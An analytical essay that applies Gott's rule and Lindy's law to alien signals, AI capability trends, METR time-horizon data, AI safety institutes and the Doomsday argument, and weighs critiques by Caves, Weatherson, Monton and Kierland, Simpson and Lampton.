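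Balbi and Grimaldi doubt that long lifetimes are so common. A transmitter uses energy and needs maintenance for as long as it runs, so they expect short-lived signals to outnumber long-lived ones. They assume the probability density of a lifetime L is proportional to L^(−α), for lifetimes between one year and a billion years. α is one higher than the Pareto exponent used for Lindy's law above, because α describes the probability density at a given lifetime, while the Pareto exponent describes the chance of outlasting that lifetime.

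To see what α does, compare traces that last about 100 years with traces that last about 1,000. The longer-lived ones are ten times as easy to catch. If α is 1, both kinds are equally common, so we would detect ten times as many of the longer-lived kind. If α is 2, the longer-lived kind is ten times rarer, which exactly cancels its advantage. If α is 3, it is a hundred times rarer, and most of what we detect is short-lived. Balbi and Grimaldi's formula gives these limits:

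| α | What it corresponds to | 95% of all traces last less than | 95% of detected traces last less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every order of magnitude equally likely | 355 million years | 950 million years |
| 2 | Gott's rule: median remaining life equals age | 20 years | 355 million years |
| 3 | Mean remaining life equals age | 4.5 years | 20 years |

Whether Lindy's law implies that the first trace we detect will be short-lived therefore depends on which version of the law you use. If the mean remaining life grows in proportion to age, α must be greater than 2, and the preference for long-lived traces weakens and then disappears as α rises. If the median remaining life grows in proportion to age, α only has to be greater than 1, and the first trace we detect could last for hundreds of millions of years.

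The figure of 20 years also depends on the minimum lifetime, which Balbi and Grimaldi set at one year. They chose this cut-off to make the mathematics work. When α is 3, the 95% limit for a detected trace is 20 times the minimum, so if no trace lasted less than 1,000 years, the limit would be 20,000 years. The model still supports the claim that short-lived traces can dominate what we detect.

Short lifetimes also make detection harder. If α is 2 or more and traces appear at a steady rate, about 10 billion must have appeared over the galaxy's history, or roughly one a year, for one to be detectable today. If α is 1 or less, a few would be enough. A short signal from across the galaxy would typically have set out around 30,000 years ago, so its transmitter would have stopped long before we received it. An α of 1 and an α of 3 have opposite implications for what astronomers should search for,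 and nobody has yet found an alien technology that could show which is closer to the truth.

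## What has been predicted about AI progress and AI institutions?

A trend has an age, as a wall or a space programme does. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, the American writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten, used this to answer people who expect AI progress to level off soon. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he agrees with them that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that climb steeply and then flatten, but replies that you can't tell from this when the flattening will begin. United Nations forecasters, for example, kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling.

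Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For someone who can't do that and treats AI as a black box, he recommends Lindy's law as the default. He illustrates it with geysers, much as Monton and Kierland did.

### How long will the trend last?

Most people date AI's "scaling era" from 2019, when developers began improving their models largely by using more data and computing power. The trend was therefore seven years old in 2026. Under Gott's rule, the chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%. The chance that it ends within two years is the remaining 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The median estimate is that it lasts another seven years, until 2033.

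Alexander says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but his 22% chance that it ends within two years fits only the version of Lindy's law in which seven years is the median. If seven years were the mean, the exponent would be 2, and the chance would be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

The start date matters too. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, and other dates are just as easy to defend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a human would need to do the tasks that models can complete. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since.

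| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Even chance of ending by | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 2040 | 12.5% |
| 2017, invention of the transformer | 9 years | 2035 | 18% |
| 2019, usual start of the scaling era | 7 years | 2033 | 22% |
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 2030 | 33% |
| 2024, faster growth on METR's tasks | 2 years | 2028 | 50% |

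Alexander's wording best fits the last row. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last did so, and a jump from threefold to tenfold growth is surely a change of shape. Choosing between these rows requires some knowledge of AI, so anyone who can choose is no longer treating it as a black box.

The result of seven more years of growth depends heavily on the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. If that length doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, it would reach about 49,000 hours after seven years, or 25 years of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 25 million hours, or more than 12,000 years of full-time work. Either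 outcome would count as the trend continuing, and Lindy's law takes no account of whether the second is possible or could even be measured.

Alexander wants people who predict an early plateau either to produce a model of AI progress or to accept Lindy's law. This is a fair challenge to someone who is certain that progress will stop next year. But he also lists much that forecasters know, such as how data centres work and what they cost, which means few people who follow AI are ignorant enough for Lindy's law to apply as the default.

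### When will the next paradigm arrive?

Alexander applies the same arithmetic to the objection that human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to nine years ago and modern deep learning to 16 years ago. The median wait for another advance as large is therefore nine years for one like the transformer and 16 for one like deep learning. There is a 25% chance that the wait is less than a third of the median, which is three years for the former and a little over five for the latter. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks today's methods can't produce human-level AI should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

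These dates are for inventing a paradigm, and turning it into human-level AI could take longer. For example, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they already have enough computing power to try a new idea at full size.

Readers objected that he was doing statistics with one data point. Another complaint was that the forecast gets worse as the event approaches. Suppose something replaces the transformer in 2034. In 2033 the transformer will be 16 years old, and Lindy's law will give it a median of 16 more years. This is odd, but it isn't a mistake for someone who knows only the transformer's age. As with Laplace's urn, a long run without the event is evidence that the event is rare.

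The better objection is that we know more about AI research than a single age. Alexander lists landmarks in 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, so we can work from gaps of 43, seven, five and two years. The gaps might be shrinking because research is speeding up, or because we count smaller advances as landmarks when they are recent. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to bring the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law "a useful upper bound". He presumably means its median, since the law also gives a 5% chance of waiting more than 171 years for the next advance comparable to the transformer.

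### Has the trend ended yet?

Progress continued after Alexander's post. In June, METR's (2026) evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November, METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models are improving at this task too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

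This is almost no evidence about whether Lindy's law was the right default, because the rule gave a seven-year-old trend a 93% chance of surviving the six months from May to November, and nearly every other forecast would have been similar.

The trend also may not have survived, if a change of shape counts as an end. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. But if the finding is right, the trend had already changed shape seven months before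 Alexander wrote, and his rule would have given a median of seven more months instead of seven more years. The people he was arguing with feared, or hoped for, a slowdown, but a rule about when a trend will change can't be used to predict whether it will speed up or slow down.

Whether there is one exponential trend at all depends on the measure:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.
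- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

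Naam also finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies. A forecaster therefore has to choose which trend's age to measure before applying Lindy's law.

### Do we live at a special time?

Two years earlier, in 2024, Alexander had been on the other side of an argument about the temporal Copernican principle. The American writer Freddie deBoer used the principle against the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform human history soon. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which about 250,000 have passed. A life of 100 years covers a tiny part of that, so deBoer thinks it very unlikely to overlap with the most important period. He puts the share at 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which helps his case.

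DeBoer says that it would take extraordinary evidence to show that we live at a special time, and that people tend to overrate their own era. He also thinks recent technology is less impressive than people suppose, because electricity, sanitation and the other great inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970 changed lives far more than the iPhone has.

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects that deBoer spreads important events evenly over years. That is right for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on what humans are doing. But you would expect great playwrights to be spread evenly over people, and about 7% of all the people ever born are alive now. Alexander spreads inventions evenly over technical and economic progress, because nobody would expect nuclear weapons to be as likely to appear in a Stone Age century as in the twentieth.

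Progress is difficult to measure. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born, so two thirds of all growth in output has happened in his lifetime. Alexander thinks proportional growth is a better measure, because a tenfold improvement in farming matters more than a 1% improvement to a modern tractor. By that measure, the share is about 20%. A similar calculation with productivity gives about 15%, which Alexander takes as his best guess for the chance that the most important advance so far falls in one lifetime. He then defines a "singularity" as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since there have been two of those, he doubles the 15% to get about 30%.

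| Events spread evenly over | Alexander's example | Chance for one lifetime | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Largest asteroid strike | 0.03% | 3,000 to 1 |
| People | Greatest playwright | 7% | 13 to 1 |
| Technical progress | Most important invention | 15% | 6 to 1 |
| Technical progress, two events | Economic revolution | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |

The last column shows how strongly the evidence would have to favour an AI revolution in our lifetime to make it as likely as not. The factor is 3,000 by deBoer's count and between two and three by Alexander's. Ordinary evidence about AI could supply the smaller factor.

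Alexander is right that years are the wrong thing to count for inventions, but his 15% and 30% are less reliable than they look. The 20% figure for output implies that growth began from a world economy of about half a trillion dollars. If it began instead with 10,000 people each living on the equivalent of $500 a year, the threefold growth in deBoer's lifetime would be only about 6% of the total. Alexander also uses a share of past progress as the chance of a future event, which assumes that the next lifetime will bring roughly as much progress as the last.

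He thinks people should drop these numbers as soon as they have more specific evidence. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. One of deBoer's readers made the same point about plane crashes, which are extremely rare, though that is little comfort to a passenger who has just seen a wing come off. The reader thought nuclear weapons were similar evidence of danger.

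### Special times and remaining time

A claim that we live at a special time is different from a claim about how long something will last. The industrial revolution was a special time, and humanity carried on after it. Humanity could also dwindle away over thousands of years without any one century being pivotal.

DeBoer assumes how long humanity will last and calculates the chance that a given lifetime is the important one, whereas Gott's rule estimates how long humanity will last by assuming that the present is ordinary. The two approaches can easily conflict. If humanity has another 50,000 years, as deBoer supposes, there will be 6.5 trillion more births at today's rate, which would put us among the first 2% of all humans. Anyone who insists that we hold no special place in the order of births should find that suspicious. DeBoer uses his principle to calm people about the apocalypse, but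 it becomes an argument for an earlier end if you count births instead of years.

Alexander notices part of this problem. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the humans who ever lived would have been alive to see it, so it wouldn't be much of a coincidence that you were one of them. But he sees that this doesn't mean there is a 7% chance that the world will end in your lifetime. He suspects that the Doomsday argument could be used to work out that chance, but admits he isn't sure how.

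Gott's rule does give a probability of extinction. At 130 million births a year, it takes 63 years for as many people to be born as are alive today, about 8.2 billion. Counting births, with 117 billion so far, the chance that humanity ends within that time is 8.2/(117 + 8.2), or 6.5%. Counting years, with a species 200,000 years old, it is 0.03%. These figures are very close to Alexander's 7% and deBoer's corrected 0.033%, because Alexander counts births and deBoer counts years. But they are probabilities of extinction only for someone who holds the vague prior, and neither author argues for that prior.

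### When will advanced AI arrive?

In a 2015 post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, used Gott's rule to estimate when AI would arrive, rather than when something would end. He dated the start of AI research to 1950, which made it 65 years old. If 2015 was a random moment between the start of the research and its success, there was a 50% chance of "Strong AI" by 2080. He put the 95% limit at 1,300 years, but that is 20 times the age of the research and includes the 65 years already past, so the limit on the remaining time is 1,235 years.

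Turchin then counted research instead of years, much as the Doomsday argument counts births. He assumed that the amount of AI research doubles every five years, so the next five years would contain as much research as all previous years combined. This gave a 50% chance of success by 2020 and a 95% chance by 2035.

The second date depends heavily on the doubling time. Reaching 20 times the research done so far takes 4.3 doublings. At five years each, that takes almost 22 years and puts the limit at about 2037. The publication figures Turchin quotes for 1995 to 2010 show only 50% growth every five years. At that rate a doubling takes eight and a half years, and the limit moves to about 2052. Turchin preferred a five-year doubling time because of the boom in neural networks.

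Strong AI did not arrive by 2020, but a 50% forecast should fail half the time. The 2035 limit has not yet passed, and it looks far less eccentric than it did in 2015 now that AI is proving famous conjectures. Anyone who expected fast progress, as Turchin did, deserves credit for that. But it is little evidence for the method, which would have given the same dates for any field with the same age and growth rate.

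The main objection to Turchin's estimate is that the same method also supports implausible conclusions. One reader asked whether we should also expect, with 75% confidence, that someone will solve the problems of the EmDrive by 2057. The EmDrive is a proposed engine that would produce thrust without expelling anything, in apparent violation of the laws of physics. Perpetual motion machines are a worse example. People have been trying to build them for about 900 years, so the same calculation gives a 10% chance that someone will succeed in the next century.

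Turchin answered that the method should work where people are making a clear effort towards something physically possible. That condition excludes perpetual motion, but it means you need to know something about the goal before you can use the rule. The condition also doesn't account for difficulty, so the rule predicts the same date for any two physically possible goals that people began to pursue in 1950, even if one needs a single clever idea and the other needs a thousand.

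Another reader suggested that Turchin claim a 95% chance that the exponential growth of human AI research will have stopped by 2035, rather than a 95% chance that AI will have arrived by then. The growth might stop because AI had succeeded, the money ran out, researchers found something more interesting to do, or a catastrophe intervened. This claim fits Gott's rule, which estimates when a period will end but not why. It is much more defensible than the original, but it no longer predicts when AI will arrive.

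Turchin raised some doubts about his own forecast. He hadn't chosen his moment at random, because he could apply the argument only after Gott had published it. Measuring AI's progress by the amount of research also suggests that the forecaster should be a random AI researcher, and Turchin wasn't one.

### How long will an AI institute last?

In the same discussion, a reader listed dates by which various institutions had a 75% chance of being gone: 2045 for the start-up investor Y Combinator, 2069 for Google, 2135 for Microsoft, 2732 for the United States and 4862 for Britain. The date for LessWrong, the forum on which Turchin was writing, was 2020. That looks like a mistake, since LessWrong opened in 2009 and adding three times its age in 2015 to that year gives 2033. LessWrong was still active in November 2026, when ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's data appeared there. Another reader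 saw no plausible reason to expect Microsoft to outlast Google, or Britain to outlast the United States.

Gott's rule can be applied to a government institute for AI safety that is three years old, roughly the age of Britain's, which opened in November 2023. The rule gives a 95% chance that the institute will last between four more weeks and 117 more years, a 25% chance that it will close within a year, and a 50% chance that it will close within three.

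Anyone who works there could do better by looking at the budget. Governments usually fund such bodies for fixed periods, so the risk of closure is low while the money lasts and jumps when it comes up for renewal. Suppose the institute has funding for two years, followed by a review with a 30% chance of closing it, and a 2% chance each year of closing for some other reason. These numbers are invented, but an insider could replace them with informed ones:

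| Chance of closing within | Gott's rule | With the budget known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 2% |
| 2 years | 40% | 4% |
| 3 years | 50% | 34% |

The rule overstates the risk for the first two years and does not account for the review. It would badly mislead someone deciding whether to take a two-year job at the institute.

How long an institute lasts also depends on its legal basis. A minister can probably close an institute that a previous minister set up by administrative decision, but closing one that parliament created by statute may require a vote, which takes time and gives its supporters a chance to object. Gott's rule gives the same range for two institutes of the same age, even if one has a statute and long-term funding and the other has a one-year grant.

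Politics affects when and how the institute ends. An election can bring in a government that wants to spend the money elsewhere, while a serious AI accident could make the institute almost impossible to abolish. Governments also merge and rename bodies more readily than they shut them down. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If the new name marks a new institution, its age in December 2026 is about 22 months, and the 95% range shrinks to between 17 days and 71 years. Deciding whether it does requires examining what happened to the institute's staff, powers and work.

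## Is the present a random moment in a thing's lifetime?

Gott's rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between a thing's beginning and its end. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the thing's age, but using the rule requires knowing it, and Caves argues that learning the age changes those odds.

His simplest example is a timer that always runs for 30 minutes and then releases poison gas. Suppose you wake up to hear it ticking but can't see its face. You are equally likely to be at any point in the half-hour, so there is an even chance that more time remains than has passed. Then you look at the timer and see that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule still gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, but you know you have exactly ten.

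### What changes when you learn the age

Most lifetimes vary, so Caves works with a distribution of them. Write f(t) for the probability density of a total lifetime of t years, S(t) for the share of things that survive to age t, and m for the mean lifetime. Suppose that new things start at a steady rate and you come across one at a random time. If a is its past and b is its future, their joint density is

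f(a + b) / m.

If the present is a random moment in a thing's lifetime, the probability that it has a past of length a and a future of length b depends only on the total, a + b. A thing that lasts ten years is as likely to be one year old with nine left as nine years old with one left. Past and future are therefore interchangeable, so the future is longer than the past in half of all cases, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. By the same reasoning, the future is more than Y times as long as the past in 1/(1 + Y) of cases, which is Gott's rule.

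Once you learn the age, only things of that age matter. The chance of at least y more years is then

S(a + y) / S(a),

or the share of things reaching age a that go on to reach age a + y. Random timing has dropped out, and you would use the same formula if you had watched the thing since its first day. Gott knew in 1969 that the Wall dated from 1961. On Caves's analysis, he should have taken whatever he already believed about how long such walls last and ruled out lifetimes of less than eight years.

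For an example, take things with a constant hazard rate and a mean life of ten years. The share surviving to age t is e^(−t/10), so the chance of lasting as long again is S(2a)/S(a), which comes to e^(−a/10):

| Age | Actual chance of lasting as long again | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 50% |
| 5 years | 61% | 50% |
| 7 years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 37% | 50% |
| 20 years | 14% | 50% |
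| 40 years | 2% | 50% |

The rule is accurate for seven-year-old things but for almost nothing else. Its errors cancel because you meet many more young things than old ones. About 63% of the things you meet are under ten years old, and only 2% are over 40. If you bet at even odds that each thing you met would last as long again, you would break even in the long run, but you would lose almost every time if you bet only on the 40-year-olds.

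Gott's 95% range makes this problem hard to see, because a range from 1/39 to 39 times the age is so wide that it usually contains the true future even where the rule's median is badly wrong. In the same example, it does so 98% of the time at age one and 90% of the time at age 40. Caves therefore recommends testing the high probabilities that the rule gives to very long futures.

Baseball provides a rough test of Gott's rule. If each of the 30 major-league clubs has the same chance of winning the World Series every year, how long a club has gone without a title has no bearing on how much longer it will wait. Gott's 1996 forecast gave the Chicago White Sox a 10% chance of a title by 2005, compared with 26% if all clubs had equal chances. They won in 2005. In 2008 Caves considered the Chicago Cubs, who had not won since 1908. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without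 a title, compared with 3.5% under equal chances. The Cubs won in 2016. The two clubs were not picked at random, since both were famous for losing, but the rule predicts a long further wait only because the wait has already been long.

### Why long-lived things are easier to meet

Gott gives a Bayesian argument that a low age should count against long lifetimes, because if a thing lasts T years, the chance of finding it in any particular year of its life is 1/T. Caves replies that you are also more likely to come across a long-lived thing in the first place, and that the two effects cancel.

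In a hypothetical town, two shops open every year, one that will close after ten years and one that will close after 100. At any time there are ten short-lived shops and 100 long-lived ones. If you walk into a shop at random, the chance that it is long-lived is 100/110, or 91%. You then learn that the shop is five years old. The town has two shops of that age, one of each kind, so the chance falls to 50%. Learning the age changed your estimate, but only back to the proportion of long-lived shops among newly opened ones.

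Suppose you forgot that long-lived shops are more numerous, and started by giving the shop you were standing in a 50% chance of being long-lived. Learning that it was five years old would then lower that chance to 9%. According to Caves, Gott makes this mistake when he combines a prior for all lifetimes with the chance of finding a thing at a given age.

Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument* that he had raised the same problem in 1997. He adds that Gott's method requires you to be sure that you could not have observed the thing before it began or after it ended. Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall did not meet this requirement, because he might have gone to Berlin in 1959, before the wall was built. The method suits the human race better, since no human can observe it before it begins or after it ends. But a longer history would contain more people who could ask the question. Whether that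 restores the cancellation depends on whether you count your own existence as evidence.

### A wager on old dogs

Late in 1999 Caves emailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about pet dogs. The replies described 24 dogs, and he put a notarised list of them in his personnel file. Six were over ten years old. For each of them, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of 2 to 1.

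By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age, so Gott would have been equally likely to win $2,000 or lose $1,000 on each bet. His expected gain would have been $500 a dog, or $3,000 in all, with an 11% chance of losing money overall.

Gott refused the bet, and Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and reports that he considered this one biased. He said that his rule works for a dog picked at random from the list, and that he expected his 95% range to prove right for about 95% of the 24 dogs. Caves answered that Gott had conceded the point by refusing. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners and found that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their ages at the time of the offer. Under Gott's rule, the chance of that result was one in 64.

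Gott was right about a dog picked at random, and Caves agrees. But if you then learn that the dog is 14 years old, you face one of the bets that Gott turned down. The same is true of a wall you know is eight years old.

However, people know roughly how long dogs live, and Gott has said that such knowledge should override his rule. Monton and Kierland call Caves uncharitable for treating the rule as universal. They admit that Gott sometimes ignores his own restriction, for example when he invites readers to forecast how long their current relationship will last. Gott also applied the rule to himself at the age of 46, predicting that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. The same rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139. The wager shows that the rule doesn't work for everything, but it leaves open how to treat things whose usual lifetimes nobody knows.

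### When do people ask?

Even before you know a thing's age, the rule holds only if you meet it at a random time in its lifetime. But people tend to ask how long something will last when it is new, booming or in trouble.

In *Against the Copernicans* (July 2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson offered to bet against Gott's rule on the iPhone, then three weeks old. Under the rule, it had an even chance of lasting another three weeks and about a 0.3% chance of lasting until now. One reader objected that this was obviously a special time in the iPhone's history. Weatherson replied that if he knew something special about the iPhone, he knew something special about nearly everything, which would make the rule useless.

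Suppose people are ten times as likely to ask about a technology during the first tenth of its life as at any later time. Then 53% of the questions come in that first tenth, so the chance that the technology's future is at least nine times as long as its past is also 53%, whereas Gott's rule gives 10%. If people are instead ten times as likely to ask during the last tenth, there is a 53% chance that the technology's future is less than a ninth as long as its past.

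The Berlin Wall stood for about 28 years, so Gott's 95% range was wrong for anyone who used it in the Wall's last eight and a half months. That period included the summer and autumn of 1989, when East Germans were leaving through Hungary and people around the world were wondering about the Wall. On 1 November, the rule gave the Wall less than a one in 1,000 chance of falling within eight days, and it fell eight days later. Another of Weatherson's readers complained that someone who relies on the method will always be surprised when a thing ends.

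The number of people who could ask how long a technology will last also changes over its lifetime. If its users double every five years until it suddenly disappears, about half of their total years of use fall in the last five years. A randomly chosen user then has roughly an even chance of being within five years of the end. For a 20-year-old technology, Gott's rule gives a 20% chance. A technology that fades away slowly has fewer users near its end, so the bias towards late moments would be smaller or might reverse.

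A thing's age can still be informative when you observe it at a special moment. Monton and Kierland imagine a geyser that turns purple exactly once during its eruption, and a park ranger who takes you to see it happen. You have no idea whether geysers turn purple early or late, so the eruption's age is as informative as if you had come across the geyser by chance. But if a tour bus takes you to see a geyser start erupting, you can't use the eruption's low age to estimate how long it will last, because you would have seen those first few minutes whether it was going to last an hour or years.

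Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, points out that nobody could think of the Doomsday argument before people had writing, mathematics and a theory of probability. The period in which people discuss it is therefore "systematic, not random", and it would begin at the same point in history whether humanity had a short future or a long one. This is a good reason to doubt that people who discuss the argument are a random sample of all humans. It does less to explain why we are so early if people will go on discussing the argument for millions of years, though Lampton suggests that we may soon outgrow it.

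### Two plays

Weatherson also argues briefly that Gott's rule gives absurd results when you apply it to more than one thing. Suppose play A has been running for 30 weeks and play B for ten. Under the rule, the chance of running for another ten weeks is 30/40, or 75%, for A and 10/20, or 50%, for B. But the period during which both plays have been running is also ten weeks old, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another ten weeks.

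If there is a 50% chance that B is still running, and also a 50% chance that both plays are, then A is certain to be running whenever B is. The same holds for any number of weeks. The fact that A opened first would be enough to conclude that it will not close before B.

Several readers thought Weatherson had misapplied the rule. The period when both plays are running ends when either closes, so we should expect it to be shorter than either run. If the plays are independent, the chance that both last another ten weeks is 75% × 50%, or 37.5%. Weatherson replied that if knowing how the three periods are related counts as extra information, we always have such information and can never use the rule, but if it doesn't count, the rule leads to absurdity.

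The readers have the stronger argument about the plays. You can apply the rule to each play and then work out the chance for both, because we know something about the combined period besides its age. But many of the things Gott forecasts are also combinations. Human spaceflight needs money, rockets and political support, and it ends when any of these runs out. Applying the rule to the whole programme gives one forecast, while applying it to each part and multiplying the chances gives another, and you can't tell from the ages alone which to use.

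### When is age informative?

Monton, one of the rule's main defenders, started out as a critic. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), he and Roush argued that Gott wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument refutes itself. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's online record saying he now thought Gott "mostly right", provided we have no other information. His paper with Kierland followed a year later.

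The objection about updating doesn't hold, at least for Gott's Bayesian version, because its predictions stay consistent as a thing ages. Gott's rule gives a ten-minute-old geyser a one in eight chance of reaching 80 minutes and an even chance of reaching 20. If the geyser reaches 20 minutes, Bayes's rule doubles the one in eight to one in four. Applying Gott's rule afresh to a 20-minute-old geyser gives the same answer.

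Monton and Kierland's most important reply to Caves is that the initial 50% in the town with two kinds of shop could describe the shops that exist now. Caves's cancellation works if the 50% describes new shops. If it describes existing shops, it already allows for the greater number of long-lived ones among them, so learning that a shop is five years old should lower the chance that it is long-lived to 9%, as Gott's argument requires. Monton and Kierland think a visitor who knows nothing about geysers can reasonably start from existing geysers in the same way, because the visitor has no reason to make different forecasts for one that has been erupting for ten minutes and one that has been erupting for ten years, apart from changing the units.

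This reply is coherent, but it concedes that the forecast depends on what you assume about the lifetimes of things that exist today, and not just on having arrived at a random time. Monton and Kierland accept this, and say that your prior determines whether a thing's age is informative at all. Caves calls Gott's rule "your best bet" when you can't identify any time scale for the thing. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, and still disagree mostly about how often anyone knows that little.

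Two further replies are that things may not start at a steady rate and that observers may be more likely to meet them at some stages than at others. If either is true, the cancellation can fail, and age can carry information that Caves's analysis leaves out. But either could make a long future more likely or less likely, so neither supports Gott's particular numbers.

Age can also be informative on Caves's analysis, because S(a + y)/S(a) usually changes with a. A couple who have been together for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago. Monton and Kierland call this a "Gott-like shift" and the opposite pattern, seen in people past infancy, an "anti-Gott-like shift". Both shifts follow from how many marriages or people survive to each age.

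Some of the rule's appeal may also come from inferences about how well things are built, which Gott's official argument does not use. Gott notes that of the ancient wonders still standing when Antipater of Sidon's list appeared, only the pyramids survive, and they were by far the oldest. He also advises travellers to avoid ships that have not already completed many successful voyages. This advice is sensible, but Monton and Kierland point out that we may be inferring sturdy construction from a long record and then predicting a long future from the construction.

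The economist John Quiggin (2007) points out in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* that social scientists have a standard method for such questions, called survival analysis. Labour economists, for example, often know only how long people who are still unemployed have been out of work. They look for a distribution that fits many of these unfinished spells and use it to forecast how long the spells will last. This is much harder with a single case, but the forecaster usually knows something about it besides its age. Quiggin's example is human spaceflight, where missions scheduled years ahead make an early end much less likely than Gott's rule implies.

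### Latitude and birth rank

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) defends applying the random draw to humanity itself. Most people who don't know their blood type assume it is probably a common one, which makes sense only if they regard themselves as ordinary humans. Simpson sees no reason to treat their place in the order of births differently. With a birth rank of roughly 100 billion, his version of the argument gives a 13% chance that humanity will die out before the end of this century.

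We know our own birth rank but not the distribution it comes from. Blood type is not a close parallel, because there we know the distribution but not our own place in it. Simpson's better comparison is with latitude. Suppose you know how many people were born south of your birthplace but nothing about what lies to the north. He argues that the number to the south is then a reasonable estimate of the number to the north, whether you are counting Scots, Europeans or all humans.

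Simpson was born at about 56°N, and only about 1% of the world's people live north of that. If he had applied the method to his own latitude, he would have overestimated the number of people living farther north roughly a hundredfold. He accepts that the method must fail for people at the extremes. This is consistent with the method working for most people, but anyone who already has reason to think they are at an extreme has little reason to rely on it.

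Simpson also warns against choosing a landmark to measure from because it is close. Few people live between his university in Barcelona and the Mediterranean, but that is no reason to think that few live north of the university. Similarly, relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but Simpson says that nobody should use this to predict an imminent apocalypse, since there will always be some recent landmark. The warning applies equally to measuring the age of an AI trend from the latest breakthrough.

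Lampton (2020), in a second paper with the main title *Doomsday*, replies that we know the whole distribution of people by latitude but only the beginning of the distribution by time. This is true, but Simpson deliberately hides everything to the north in the example. Whether or not anyone can see the rest of the distribution, 95% of people are outside the southernmost 5%, and 95% of humans will be outside the first 5% of births. The asymmetry matters because we can check an estimate based on latitude against a map and correct it if it is often wrong for people like us, but we can't check an estimate of the future this way.

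Lampton also claims that the Doomsday argument has "no predictive power whatsoever", but his own calculation contains the full Doomsday shift. He assumes that every exact total of humans is equally likely before we know our birth rank, and finds that once we know it, a total between 10¹¹ and 10¹² is as likely as one between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. The second range contains a million times as many totals as the first, so on his assumption it began a million times as probable, and learning our birth rank removed that entire advantage.

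Simpson's last challenge is that people who estimate their own lifespan from other people's already assume they are typical, so they should assume the same about their species. But a 50-year-old who consults a mortality table assumes only that she is a typical person, not that today is a random day in her life. The table gives her chance of living another y years, S(a + y)/S(a), directly from records of people who have died. The same kind of forecast for humanity would require records of how long other intelligent species had lasted.

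## How much of the answer comes from the prior?

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Gott derived limits on the lifetime of our species from "only the assumption that you are a random intelligent observer". In 1994 P. Buch wrote to *Nature* that the rule also needs a prior over the possible durations. Buch worked out which prior would produce Gott's numbers and, as Caves reports, thought it unreasonable. Gott replied that the prior was the right one and adopted Buch's derivation.

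### The rule with a prior

Write T for the total duration and a for the present age.

1. The prior probability density of T is proportional to 1/T.
2. If you observe the thing at a random moment, the likelihood of finding it at age a is 1/T when T is at least a, and zero otherwise.
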